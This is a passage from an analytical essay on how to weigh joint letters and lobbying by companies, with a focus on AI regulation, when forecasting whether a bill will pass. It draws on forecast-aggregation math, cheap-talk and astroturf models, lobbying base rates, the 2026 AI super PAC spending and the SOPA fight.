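The last column is 1 ÷ *r*, which the effective number approaches as the list grows. At a correlation of 0.5, forty more companies would add only 0.02 to the effective number. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

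The forecast is far more sensitive to *r* when *r* is low. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.1 changes the forecast by 66 points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 changes it by two. A forecaster who is sure that the signatories have a lot in common therefore doesn't need a precise figure for *r*. One who thinks they are almost independent should check that assumption carefully, since even a correlation of 0.05 would bring the forecast down to 57 per cent.

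### When the formula is exact

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) proved in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* that, when forecasts are simply averaged, the formula gives the average error of groups of any size drawn from a larger pool, even if some pairs are more closely correlated than others. For this to hold, *r* must be the average covariance divided by the average variance.

Turning the effective number into a probability takes stronger assumptions. Kahn (2012) derived the same expression for experts who state probabilities in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*. The expression is exact if the experts are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, and the logarithms of their odds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread whether or not the event happens. Each expert's evidence then counts for 1 ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) of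 what it would count for alone. In Kahn's example, two slightly overconfident experts put the chance of an event at 70 and 80 per cent, starting from even odds. If their errors are almost identical, the best combined forecast is 76 per cent, between the two. If the experts are independent, it is 88 per cent, higher than either forecast, because each has evidence that the other lacks.

These formulas use the correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed. Two good judges with separate evidence will often agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they share a source.

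Signatures are yes-or-no choices, so for a joint letter the formula is only a guide. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers shared information in both yes-or-no and normally distributed cases, and the two can give quite different forecasts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a trade association decides for all forty companies at once, signing 60 per cent of the time if the bill will pass and 50 per cent if it will fail. Otherwise each company decides separately, with the same probabilities. The correlation between any two companies is then 0.1, for which the table gives a forecast of 33 per cent. But even if the bill will pass, the chance that forty companies deciding separately would all sign is about one in 750 million. If all forty sign, the association almost certainly decided for them, so the letter counts as one signature and the right forecast is 12 per cent.

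If 24 companies sign and 16 refuse, the association cannot have decided for everyone, so the choices are independent. Each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The combined ratio is 1.2²⁴ × 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.2, which raises the forecast to 20 per cent. Under these assumptions, a divided industry is better evidence than a unanimous one, but only a forecaster who knows about the refusals can use it.

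### Guessing the correlation

Nobody appears to have measured *r* for companies that sign letters about AI, and there are too few past bills to estimate it from. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of past cases needed to learn the best way of combining experts' forecasts grows exponentially with the number of experts, because the forecasts could be correlated in any way. If the experts are known to be independent, the number of cases needed does not depend on how many experts there are. Companies that lobby together are not independent, so a forecaster has to estimate *r* by judgment.

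Diebold, Mora and Shin studied professional economists' forecasts from 1968 to 2023 in a survey of American forecasters that has had around 40 participants since 1990. They estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for errors about economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for errors about inflation. At those levels, forty economists provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Part of the correlation comes from shocks that no economist could have foreseen. Bills also face shocks, such as a scandal or a sudden change of leadership, and the companies that support a bill share lawyers and trade bodies as well.

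A correlation of about 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for a letter from one industry. This is a rule of thumb, and the evidence from tracing the letter should move it:

- **Trade bodies.** Members of the body that organised the letter may have made one decision between them, which would put *r* at 0.9 or higher. Those who had to opt in separately deserve a lower figure.
- **Wording.** Identical exceptions or a shared mistake in a statistic point to a common draft and a figure near 0.9. The separate submissions from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the AI Action Plan, which asked for different kinds of preemption, might justify 0.4 or 0.5.
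- **Funders.** A grant from an interested company within the past year should raise *r*, even if the recipient sincerely holds the view.

The last adjustment is there because a grant may affect whether a group speaks as well as what it thinks. In Bertrand and colleagues' data, about a tenth of the average company's comments on federal rules had a matching comment from a nonprofit it had recently supported.

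Companies and groups with different funders and separately written statements might warrant a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Zero is hardly ever right because, according to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are almost always positively correlated. The paper recommends using different data or different methods to get independent forecasts, and a forecaster can apply the same test to a letter. If a cloud provider estimated a bill's cost from its own audits and a hospital chain estimated it from its own contracts, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two cloud providers that read the same consultant's report.

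The formula also works for lists that contain clusters, as most do. Suppose the forty signatories fall into four groups of ten. The correlation is 0.9 within a group, because its members share a trade body, and 0.2 between groups. The denominator for each signatory is 1 + (9 × 0.9) + (30 × 0.2), or 15.1, so the list is worth 40 ÷ 15.1, or 2.6 voices. It is quicker to treat each group as one voice and apply the formula to four voices with a correlation of 0.2, which gives 2.5. Either way the forecast is about 15 per cent. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that a small group of forecasters should consist mostly of the most accurate type, but a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members overlap least. So on a long list, ten loosely connected small firms could add more than ten well-informed firms that all rely on the same lobbyist.

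People can make these guesses fairly well. In experiments on judging correlations reported in *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), people's direct estimates varied less than estimates derived by other methods. Averaging the results of several methods could improve them further. A forecaster might estimate *r* directly, calculate it again from the clusters and average the two.

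### Why talk is often worth little

Correlation reduces the number of independent opinions behind an agreement, and self-interest reduces how much each opinion should change a forecast. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender and a less informed receiver who want somewhat different things. They found that the sender can convey only rough information, such as which part of a range the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

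Suppose the right strictness for an AI testing rule could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The companies know the right value and the regulator does not. The regulator wants to set the rule at that value, but the companies want it 10 points milder. If the companies named a number, the regulator would add 10 to it. Expecting this, the companies would name a lower number, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the numbers.

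A vaguer message can still be honest. The companies could say "a light rule will do" when the right value is below 70 and "a strict rule is needed" when it is above. The regulator then sets the rule at the middle of the range it has been told, which is 35 for "light" and 85 for "strict". If the right value is exactly 70, the companies want 60, which is 25 points from either rule, so they have no preference between the two. Below 70 they prefer the light rule and above 70 the strict one, so they have no reason to send a false message.

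"Strict" is the more informative message because it is rarer and narrows the range much more. A regulator who hears "light" learns only that the value is below 70, which was already 70 per cent likely. If the companies wanted a rule at least 25 points milder than the right one, they would say "light" whatever the true value was, and the regulator would learn nothing from them.

### When officials know that someone may be paying

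An interested company can try to get around this problem by paying someone more credible to speak. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models what happens when officials know that companies do this. In the model, a company's project is equally likely to do little harm or a lot. An official wants a rule as strict as the harm warrants, but the company wants the mildest rule regardless. It therefore lobbies the same way in both cases, so its lobbying has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

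An interest group can be more credible because it cares about the harm too. Suppose the right strictness is 2 if the harm is low and 4 if it is high, and a local business group wants a rule 2 points milder than the right one. The group's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants, plus 6 if it lobbies.

| Harm | What the group wants | Loss if the rule is 2 | Loss if the rule is 4 | What the milder rule is worth to the group |
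|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The group will pay 6 to lobby for the milder rule when the harm is low but not when it is high. An official who sees the group lobbying can therefore infer that the harm is low. If lobbying were free, the group would lobby whether the harm was low or high, and the official would ignore it.

Now the company starts secretly paying the group to lobby when the harm is high. The official suspects this but lacks the means to check. Since the group now lobbies in both cases, the official can't infer the level of harm from its lobbying and sets the rule at 3, the average. When the harm is high, the group gains 3 from a rule of 3 instead of 4, so the company has to pay the remaining 3 of the group's lobbying costs. If the company's loss is the square of the rule's strictness, that loss falls from 16 to 9, so the company saves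 7 by paying 3.

The official in this model is less well informed than before but isn't fooled, because 3 is the best available guess. Honest groups also suffer, because when the harm is low, the business group still pays to lobby but gets a rule of 3 instead of the 2 it would have got before. A forecaster who hears that an industry has been funding groups on one issue should likewise give less weight to unfunded groups on the same side until someone has checked them.

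Lyon and Maxwell showed that officials would be better off if companies had to disclose such spending. Senator Carl Levin wanted such a requirement in the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, but Congress took it out. Disclosure would not solve the whole problem, because a company can also openly pay a critic either to lobby regardless of the facts or never to lobby, which Lyon and Maxwell call a "bear hug". Or the company can voluntarily reduce the harm just enough that critics no longer think it worth objecting. If few groups oppose an AI company after it signs a voluntary pledge, the others may be satisfied, or they may have decided that the remaining harm isn't worth a campaign.

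Real officials probably discount support less than the official in the model does, judging by how much congressional aides trusted letters from a large company's employees. A forecaster should account for any votes the support wins as a result separately from the evidence it provides about the policy.

### Signals that keep their weight

A forecaster learns more from a position when the speaker was unlikely to take it. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) found that voters took a newspaper's leanings into account when it endorsed a candidate. They estimated only a 10 per cent chance that *The New York Times* would endorse George W. Bush in 2000, according to Nieman Lab (2008), and its endorsement of Al Gore had minimal effect. The *Denver Post*, which they had expected to favour Bush, was among the most persuasive papers when it endorsed Gore.

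Suppose a newspaper endorses Gore 95 per cent of the time when Gore is the better candidate and 85 per cent of the time when Bush is. Its endorsement of Gore has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.1, in Gore's favour. Its endorsement of Bush has a ratio of 15 ÷ 5, or 3, in Bush's favour. The newspaper's endorsement is therefore much stronger evidence when it goes against the newspaper's habit.

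The same reasoning applies to a company that breaks with its industry. A reader learned more from Anthropic's Dario Amodei criticising the moratorium than from another technology firm endorsing it, because AI developers generally stood to gain from fewer state laws. But the forecaster has to be sure what the company's interest is. Strict rules may suit a company that already follows them, and its support for them would then be less surprising. Facebook's break with its industry in 2017 calls for the same caution. A defection is also evidence about the vote, because legislators who want to oppose an industry find it easier when one of its members agrees with them.

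Spending money can be a *costly signal*, meaning one that the sender would be unlikely to send unless it were true or sincere, but only if the sum matters to the spender. A seven-figure advertising campaign is a serious commitment for a small nonprofit but a negligible expense for Meta. Where the money goes is often more informative than the amount. A donor who gives to a committee chair certain of re-election may want long-term goodwill. A donor who spends heavily in the last week before a close vote probably thinks that the vote could go either way and that money might tip it.

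Late spending of this kind is evidence that the outcome is uncertain, but not of which side will win. It should raise a forecast of 3 per cent and lower a forecast of 97 per cent. American Edge's advertisements for the moratorium in June 2025 were a good reason to think that its backers saw a real contest in the Senate. They gave little reason to expect a victory, because a side that is sure of its votes has less need to advertise.

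### Agreement as power

The best argument against this discounting is that companies can help bring about the result they agree on. Forty firms that signed a draft without reading it may share a single opinion, but each still has its own budget and lobbyists, and together they have employees in hundreds of districts. A forecaster who counts them as two voices could badly underestimate their influence.

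Hall and Deardorff's (2006) well-known theory of lobbying supports this argument. They see lobbying mainly as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Lobbyists supply policy research, political intelligence and labour, which help the legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. Nobody has to change a legislator's mind, so it doesn't matter whether the companies' opinions are independent or even well informed. Ten companies with the same opinion can still supply ten times as much staff work as one company.

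This argument is correct, so a forecaster should estimate the companies' power separately from the value of their opinions. The effective-number formula applies only to the opinions. A list of signatures is a poor measure of power, because signing takes a minute and some signatories will do nothing more. Better evidence includes lobbying reports that name the bill, new lobbyists hired to work on it, and staff lent to a sponsor's office.

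The companies' lobbying should also change the forecast only if they would have put in less effort for a bill that was going to fail. Large technology companies lobby every year, and if the base rate comes from earlier bills that they also backed, it already reflects their usual strength, so only unusual effort should count. Suppose a forecaster judges that an exceptional push would raise this bill's chances from 10 to 15 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying by the 1.43 from the signatures gives about 2.3, and the forecast becomes 20 per cent instead of 14. Even that may be too high, since some companies may have signed because they saw the push going well, in which case the calculation counts the push twice. Forecasters can estimate how often such efforts succeed from the measured record of lobbying.

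A coalition's diversity may add more to its power than its size does. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lorenz of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, which found that bills with support from a diverse set of interests were more likely to receive committee consideration. The size of the coalition and its members' campaign contributions made no detectable difference. On this evidence, a labour union or a patients' group joining a coalition of AI companies could matter more than ten more AI companies joining.

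Companies therefore have a reason to pay a variety of advocates and hide the payments. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who wrote, about advocates the company was funding to defend its weedkiller Roundup, that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background". A forecaster who discovers such an arrangement should give less weight to the advocates' opinion, but the advocates will still influence the vote until legislators find out too.

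## How often organised business gets the policy it wants

Lobbyists usually succeed when they defend an existing federal policy and fail when they try to change one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues for four years each and found this on most of them. Its figures are the best starting point for a forecast because the researchers did not choose their cases from scandals or from bills that had already reached a final vote.

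They started from the lobbying reports that organisations must file with Congress. They picked organisations at random, giving the busiest the greatest chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to describe the last issue that had crossed their desk. Between 1999 and 2002 they approached 173 lobbyists, and 98 agreed. The answers ranged from permanent trade relations with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers who see patients in nursing facilities. Baumgartner and colleagues then interviewed people on the other sides of each issue, 315 people in all, and tracked what happened:

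| | No change | Modest change | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 68 | 13 | 17 |
| After four years | 58 | 13 | 27 |

Policy had changed on 41 per cent of the issues after four years, and large changes were twice as common as small ones. A forecaster who expects a compromise by default will therefore often be wrong. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, considered 40 per cent impressive, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington.

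A particular bill has a much lower chance than that, because an issue can move through any branch of government and several bills may address it. For example, Congress dropped a provision on AIDS drugs for Africa that would have let manufacturers make generic versions without paying a licence fee, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. The sample also includes laws that Congress has to renew periodically, such as the farm bill. A defeat was seldom final, since lobbying on 87 of the 98 issues continued after the first two years, so a forecast needs to specify a date as well as a policy.

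### Why the richer side often loses

Baumgartner and colleagues sorted the people on each issue into sides by the outcome they wanted, whether or not they worked together. They compared the sides' budgets, lobbyists, campaign donations and other resources. The side with more of a given resource got what it wanted between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the resource, which is close to chance. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

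One reason is that rich groups usually face other rich groups. One side was much richer than the other on only 19 issues. The richer side sought change on 12 of them and got some on five, which is no better than the rate for all issues. It defended existing policy on the other seven and succeeded on six.

Another reason is that rich and poor groups often join the same side. In a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent excise tax on telephone calls, the phone companies paid for everything and recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans, who said they had unusually high long-distance bills. A member of the coalition told the researchers, "you have to put a human face on this". The recruits sincerely wanted the tax abolished, and the coalition had money, members and a good argument, but it did not succeed during the period of the study.

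Baumgartner and colleagues found that money did help when they compared each side with its opponents and took account of other factors. From the bottom fifth of resource advantage to the top fifth, defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years rose from 76 to 94 per cent, and challengers' chance of winning at least a modest change rose from 17 to 32 per cent. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 5 for defenders and 2.3 for challengers. After four years, the advantage had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

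The White House's position mattered more than money. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, but a 29 per cent chance when it was. Challengers had a 24 per cent chance of some change, or 6 per cent if the administration opposed them. Presidents probably avoid some fights that they expect to lose, so part of this gap may reflect their choice of issues. Even so, the administration's position is the most useful single fact for a forecaster to know about a proposal.

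These results do not show that business is weak, because existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out. For years, banks earned fees on government-guaranteed student loans, and they only had to stop Congress from changing the arrangement. An industry that had already won nearly everything would look unsuccessful in a study that counted only new victories.

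The same company can therefore defend the status quo on one AI bill and challenge it on another. A developer that opposes a new federal testing requirement is a defender and has the better odds. If it asks Congress to override state laws, it is seeking change, so a forecaster should start from the challengers' figures, no matter how many companies support the override.

### When all of business is on one side

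Businesses were on opposing sides of most of the 98 issues. Business won nine of the eleven times it faced unions, and nine of the sixteen times it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. The numbers are small, but who opposes business seems to matter at least as much as whether companies are united.

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, studied American lawmaking since the Second World War on issues where business was united. He found that business lost unless the public was on its side. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention, so voters know enough to hold their representatives to account. This makes representatives more responsive to voters.

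Baumgartner and colleagues describe the problem as it affects the US Chamber of Commerce, whose positions Smith examined. The Chamber has members in almost every industry, so it can take a strong stand only on issues that affect nearly all of them. But those issues also mobilise unions, environmentalists and consumer groups. The Chamber spent $31 million on lobbying in 2006 and still could not count on winning such fights.

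Companies unite on the hardest issues, so Smith's finding does not imply that unity hurts them. On any given issue, they would probably do worse if they were divided. But industry unity on a well-publicised bill should raise a forecast of the industry's success by less than one might expect, because unity is partly a sign that the bill is the kind that attracts opposition. The forecaster will usually learn more from a good poll.

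Polls may not be fully independent evidence either. Smith also found that corporations gain most influence when they work with think tanks to shape what Americans believe government should do. If an industry has spent ten years funding research on the cost of regulation, some public support for its position may result from that spending. This doesn't make the support less useful for predicting a vote, but it is a reason not to count the poll and the industry's position as separate evidence that the policy is good.

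Salience, or how much attention the public pays to an issue, may also affect whether policy changes. In the 98-issue study, policy changed within four years on about a third of the issues with low or moderate salience and on more than half of those with higher salience. The relationship was not statistically significant, and Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that the press pays more attention when change is already likely. Their result is compatible with Smith's because it concerns how often policy changes, not who gets their way when it does.

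### Do the rich get what they want?

The best-known evidence for business influence is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 proposed policies that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They concluded that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost none. Many news stories took this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy.

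Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stressed that the paper's main claim was about causes, and that the two groups' preferences were highly correlated in its data. According to Washington Monthly's *to influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that the two groups agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, and that when they disagreed the rich won only a little more often.

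Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, raised a deeper problem. To separate the groups, Gilens had earlier looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns showed that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. The invented figures below show how, assuming equal numbers of proposals in each row:

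| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among the proposals that the affluent like more, those with 20 percentage points more support from the poor have a 10-point higher chance of adoption. The same is true among the proposals that the poor like more. But if a researcher combines all four rows, the poor seem to have no influence, because proposals have a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support them. When support among the affluent rises through the same levels, the chance rises from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent.

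The figures fit equally well with a government that follows only the affluent and with one that responds to both groups but has another reason, such as pressure from organised interests, to favour the kinds of proposal that the affluent happen to prefer. Enns accepts that correcting for the paradox does not settle the matter. The opinions of middle-income and affluent Americans are correlated at 0.94 in Gilens's data, which is too high for anyone to tell whose views policy follows. Enns also found that the method in the 2014 paper, which used all the proposals, depends heavily on an estimate of measurement error that is almost certainly too high.

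This dispute matters less for forecasting the effect of corporate agreement than it may seem, for two reasons. First, the "affluent" in these data are people at the 90th percentile of income, whose families earned about $155,000 a year in 2022. Enns gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such people are a poor stand-in for billionaires, let alone for companies. Second, when Enns replaced the income groups with the public as a whole, he too found that policy tracked the positions of business groups.

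In Enns's model, the odds of adoption were about 11 times higher for proposals with the strongest business support in the data than for those with the strongest business opposition. They were about 22 times higher for the most popular proposal than for the least popular, though the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Enns says he cannot know whether the model is the true one. Business groups may also back some proposals because they expect them to pass. And because a single estimate combines support and opposition, it cannot show whether companies are better at passing laws or at stopping them.

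The positions of business groups predict outcomes in one dataset, but the resources of each side hardly do in the other. This may be because the studies drew on different kinds of issue. Pollsters ask about proposals that are already in the news, while the 98 issues include many that few people outside Washington had heard of. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests instead that a small top tier of established groups gets its way while the money spent by everyone else cancels out. That seems less likely, given an earlier test of a similar idea by Baumgartner and colleagues. They counted how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbying organisations were on each side and found that the number made no difference to success. On 17 issues, members of the list opposed each other.

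### Where coalitions do better

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies write the detailed rules. An agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final version. Few voters follow this process, and coalitions seem to have more success in it than in Congress. Nelson and Yackee surveyed groups involved in several agencies' rules and reported in 2012 that coalitions were more influential when their members agreed.

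Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 draft regulations that the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, reviewed before publication. Rules were more likely to change during the review when interest groups had lobbied the office, and change was more likely when only business groups had done so. This is the clearest evidence that businesses are more likely to get results when they agree and face no opposition. But a change to a draft may be small, and Baumgartner and colleagues used a stricter test, whether a side got the policy it wanted.

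Agencies also take account of who is in a coalition. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied joint comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that included different types of organisation, but not those of business-dominated or merely bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger and richer, and when few people were paying attention. Lorenz had found the same advantage for diverse coalitions in Congress, but found no such advantage for larger ones.

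Differences in competition may explain why Dwidar's result seems to conflict with Haeder and Yackee's. A business coalition in the review office often had no opposition, while one that submits public comments may be competing with hundreds of others.

Business does worse in the European Union than its reputation suggests. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) examined the positions of more than a thousand organisations on EU legislation and concluded that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. Business could protect its interests when few groups disagreed or when the elected European Parliament had a limited role. *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, a later book by the same researchers, found business no more influential than other interests.

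Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) explains some of the variation. She compared what groups wrote to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, with the texts that followed. A group's own wealth mattered less than the combined economic weight, public support and expertise of everyone on its side, so a company's chances depend heavily on who else agrees with it. This gives some support to the view that agreement among companies is a form of power, unless the other side is equally strong in these respects.

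### Blocking or enacting, agency or legislature

Three conditions account for most of the disagreement among these studies. The first is whether business wants to block a policy or get one passed. In Congress, opponents of a proposal need to win at only one stage, and the 98 issues show how large that advantage is. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research posted on an online forum, gives a 70 per cent probability that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for one. Its author warns that evidence in this field is considerably worse than in others.

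Defenders of the status quo have less of an advantage in Brussels, because most of the Commission's proposals become law in some form. Companies there are usually trying to soften a law that is likely to pass, so the American figures for blocking do not apply. Forecasters of EU policy should ask what the final text will say more often than whether a law will pass.

Venue matters because it determines who else takes part. Voting members of Congress answer to the public, and any member can contest a proposal. An agency or a White House review office deals mainly with the people who approach it. Some of the most successful lobbying may happen before an agency proposes a rule. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2014) studied off-the-record conversations between lobbyists and officials at seven federal agencies. These conversations can shape a rule before publication or keep it off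 the agenda. Studies of proposed rules miss those that agencies never propose, so they probably understate how often business wins.

The last condition, salience, is the easiest to observe. Smith, Dwidar, and Dür and colleagues all found that business or coalitions did better on quiet or uncontested issues. *Informational Lobbying* gives a 65 per cent probability that lobbying works better when the public is not paying attention. On these findings, a united technology industry is more likely to succeed when it wants an obscure agency to leave a technical standard alone than when it wants Congress to pass a law that has already been in the news.

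An issue can also change categories during a campaign. Baumgartner and colleagues found that groups wait to see whether a proposal has momentum before they spend money on it. In an earlier study of 137 issues, Baumgartner and Beth Leech found that 5 per cent of the issues attracted 45 per cent of the lobbying. A forecaster should therefore treat a sudden influx of lobbyists, like a burst of late spending, as a sign of a real contest, not of who will win it.

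### How to pad a winning record

Companies and their allies often cite their own success rates, and legislators may take these rates seriously. In November 2026 a spokesman for Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry, told a newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races where it had spent money, or 92 per cent.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Her total of 84 wins in 92 races evidently covers a different list of races from the spokesman's, so the two counts can't be combined. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

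A network can have a high win rate even if its money has no effect. Suppose it backs 74 favourites, each with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and 18 candidates in competitive races, each with an even chance. It can expect about 72 wins from the favourites and nine from the competitive races, which is 81 out of 92, or 88 per cent.

Ten wins out of 18 is also close to what chance would produce, since 18 tosses of a fair coin would give at least ten heads 41 per cent of the time. The money may still have helped if the network backed candidates who were slightly behind. A better test would compare each result with the odds that forecasters gave before the spending began.

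White describes the small donations to safe candidates as a way of rewarding loyalty and improving the win rate. She attributes much of the network's leverage to legislators' fear of it. Fairshake had earlier cited a 91 per cent win rate in 2024 as proof of what voters wanted. But in 2026 the industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio, and Brown won. If legislators notice, they may be less afraid in 2027 than they were in 2025 to oppose a bill the industry supports, whatever win rate it reports.

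A trade association can also appear influential by opposing bills that would have failed anyway. If 5 in every 100 bills become law, an association that opposes 100 bills at random can report about 95 victories. Its list of defeated bills is useful evidence of influence only if it identifies which ones had a serious chance of passing.

### The AI industry's election

AI companies and their executives paid for both sides of the 2026 campaign. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, launched with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left at the end. Anthropic backs its rival, Public First.

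Their biggest contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future could count the result as a win and Public First would have to count it as a loss, but the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The better-funded camp lost, which fits the pattern in Baumgartner and colleagues' data. One primary is not enough to tell whether the attacks hurt Bores, whether Public First's support helped him less than it hoped, or whether New Yorkers preferred Lasher.

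In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but left out some of its own losses. *Fortune* found that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. Democrats took both houses by wide margins that year, and Republicans would have lost many of those seats with or without AI money. Within the industry, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

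The spending shows that AI companies care about the next Congress and disagree about what it should do, so "the AI industry" is a poor name for either network. The results give forecasters no reason to think a bill is more likely to pass because a network with a high win rate supports it.

### Base rates for a forecast

The table gives starting points. The rows from the 98-issue study overlap, so a forecaster should use the closest one rather than multiply several together. They all cover issues that advocates were already working on, and the chance for any one named bill is lower.

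| Situation | How often | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal policy changes at all on an issue that lobbyists are working on | 31% in two years, 41% in four | Issues from 1999 to 2002; counts action by any branch |
| The change is significant | 17% in two years, 28% in four | The researchers judged what was significant |
| Challengers win some change in two years | 24%, or 6% if the administration opposes them | Modelled estimates; presidents choose their fights |
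| Defenders keep existing policy for two years | 88%, or 29% if the administration wants change | Modelled from only 63 sides |
| The richer side gets its way | 45% to 56% | Says little about the few issues with a very large gap |
| Business beats unions | 9 of 11 issues | Very few cases; other groups also took part |
| Business beats a coalition that includes citizen groups | 9 of 16 issues | Very few cases |
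| A candidate backed by Fairshake wins a competitive race | 10 of 18 races in 2026 | One network in one election; measures seats, not laws |

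## Earlier technology policy fights compared with expectations

Base rates show how policy fights usually end, but companies sometimes lose fights they seemed likely to win. Five fights over technology law between 2010 and 2022 show how this happens and how much of it people could have foreseen. In four of them, the companies or trade groups with the most prominent position at the start lost or gave way. The fairest test is to compare each result with what informed people wrote beforehand, because participants' later accounts tend to make the result look inevitable.

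### The Stop Online Piracy Act

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which Representative Lamar Smith introduced in October 2011, and its Senate counterpart, PIPA, targeted foreign websites accused of copyright infringement. The bills would have let courts order internet providers to block such sites and search engines to stop linking to them. TechCentral.ie's *US Congress set on passing SOPA* reported over 400 organisations in support, including the US Chamber of Commerce, Hollywood's trade association, the National Football League and L'Oréal. Google, Facebook, Twitter and Yahoo opposed the bills, as did digital rights groups and many network engineers.

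The same article, from early January 2012, said that PIPA's supporters "appear to have the votes to override a threatened filibuster". A House committee had rejected about 20 weakening amendments by roughly two to one, and the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, had scheduled a floor vote for January. But a late 2011 HuffPost article, reposted by MediaJustice, reported that sources in Congress and the lobbying industry thought the Senate bill's chances would be much slimmer in an election year.

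*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) traced how the opposition spread. The study collected 9,757 online stories about SOPA, PIPA and an earlier version of the bill, published between September 2010 and January 2012, and mapped the links between the sites that published them. For more than a year the critics were mostly technology news sites and small campaign groups, including Demand Progress, which years later organised the civil society letter against the AI moratorium. Senator Ron Wyden gave them more time by twice blocking the Senate bill. Reddit, Wikipedia, Google and other large players joined in from mid-November 2011, followed by millions of people in the week of 18 January 2012. About a third of all the stories were published that week.

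Benkler and colleagues found that arguments from obscure sites reached a large audience because better-known sites linked to them. Supporters had long said that piracy cost the US economy $58 billion a year, and mainstream outlets repeated the figure. On 3 January Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, debunked the figure in a blog post. Few sites linked to the post directly, but the news site Techdirt did, and Reddit users then shared Techdirt's article. As in the cascade model, many people had repeated a claim with little evidence behind it.

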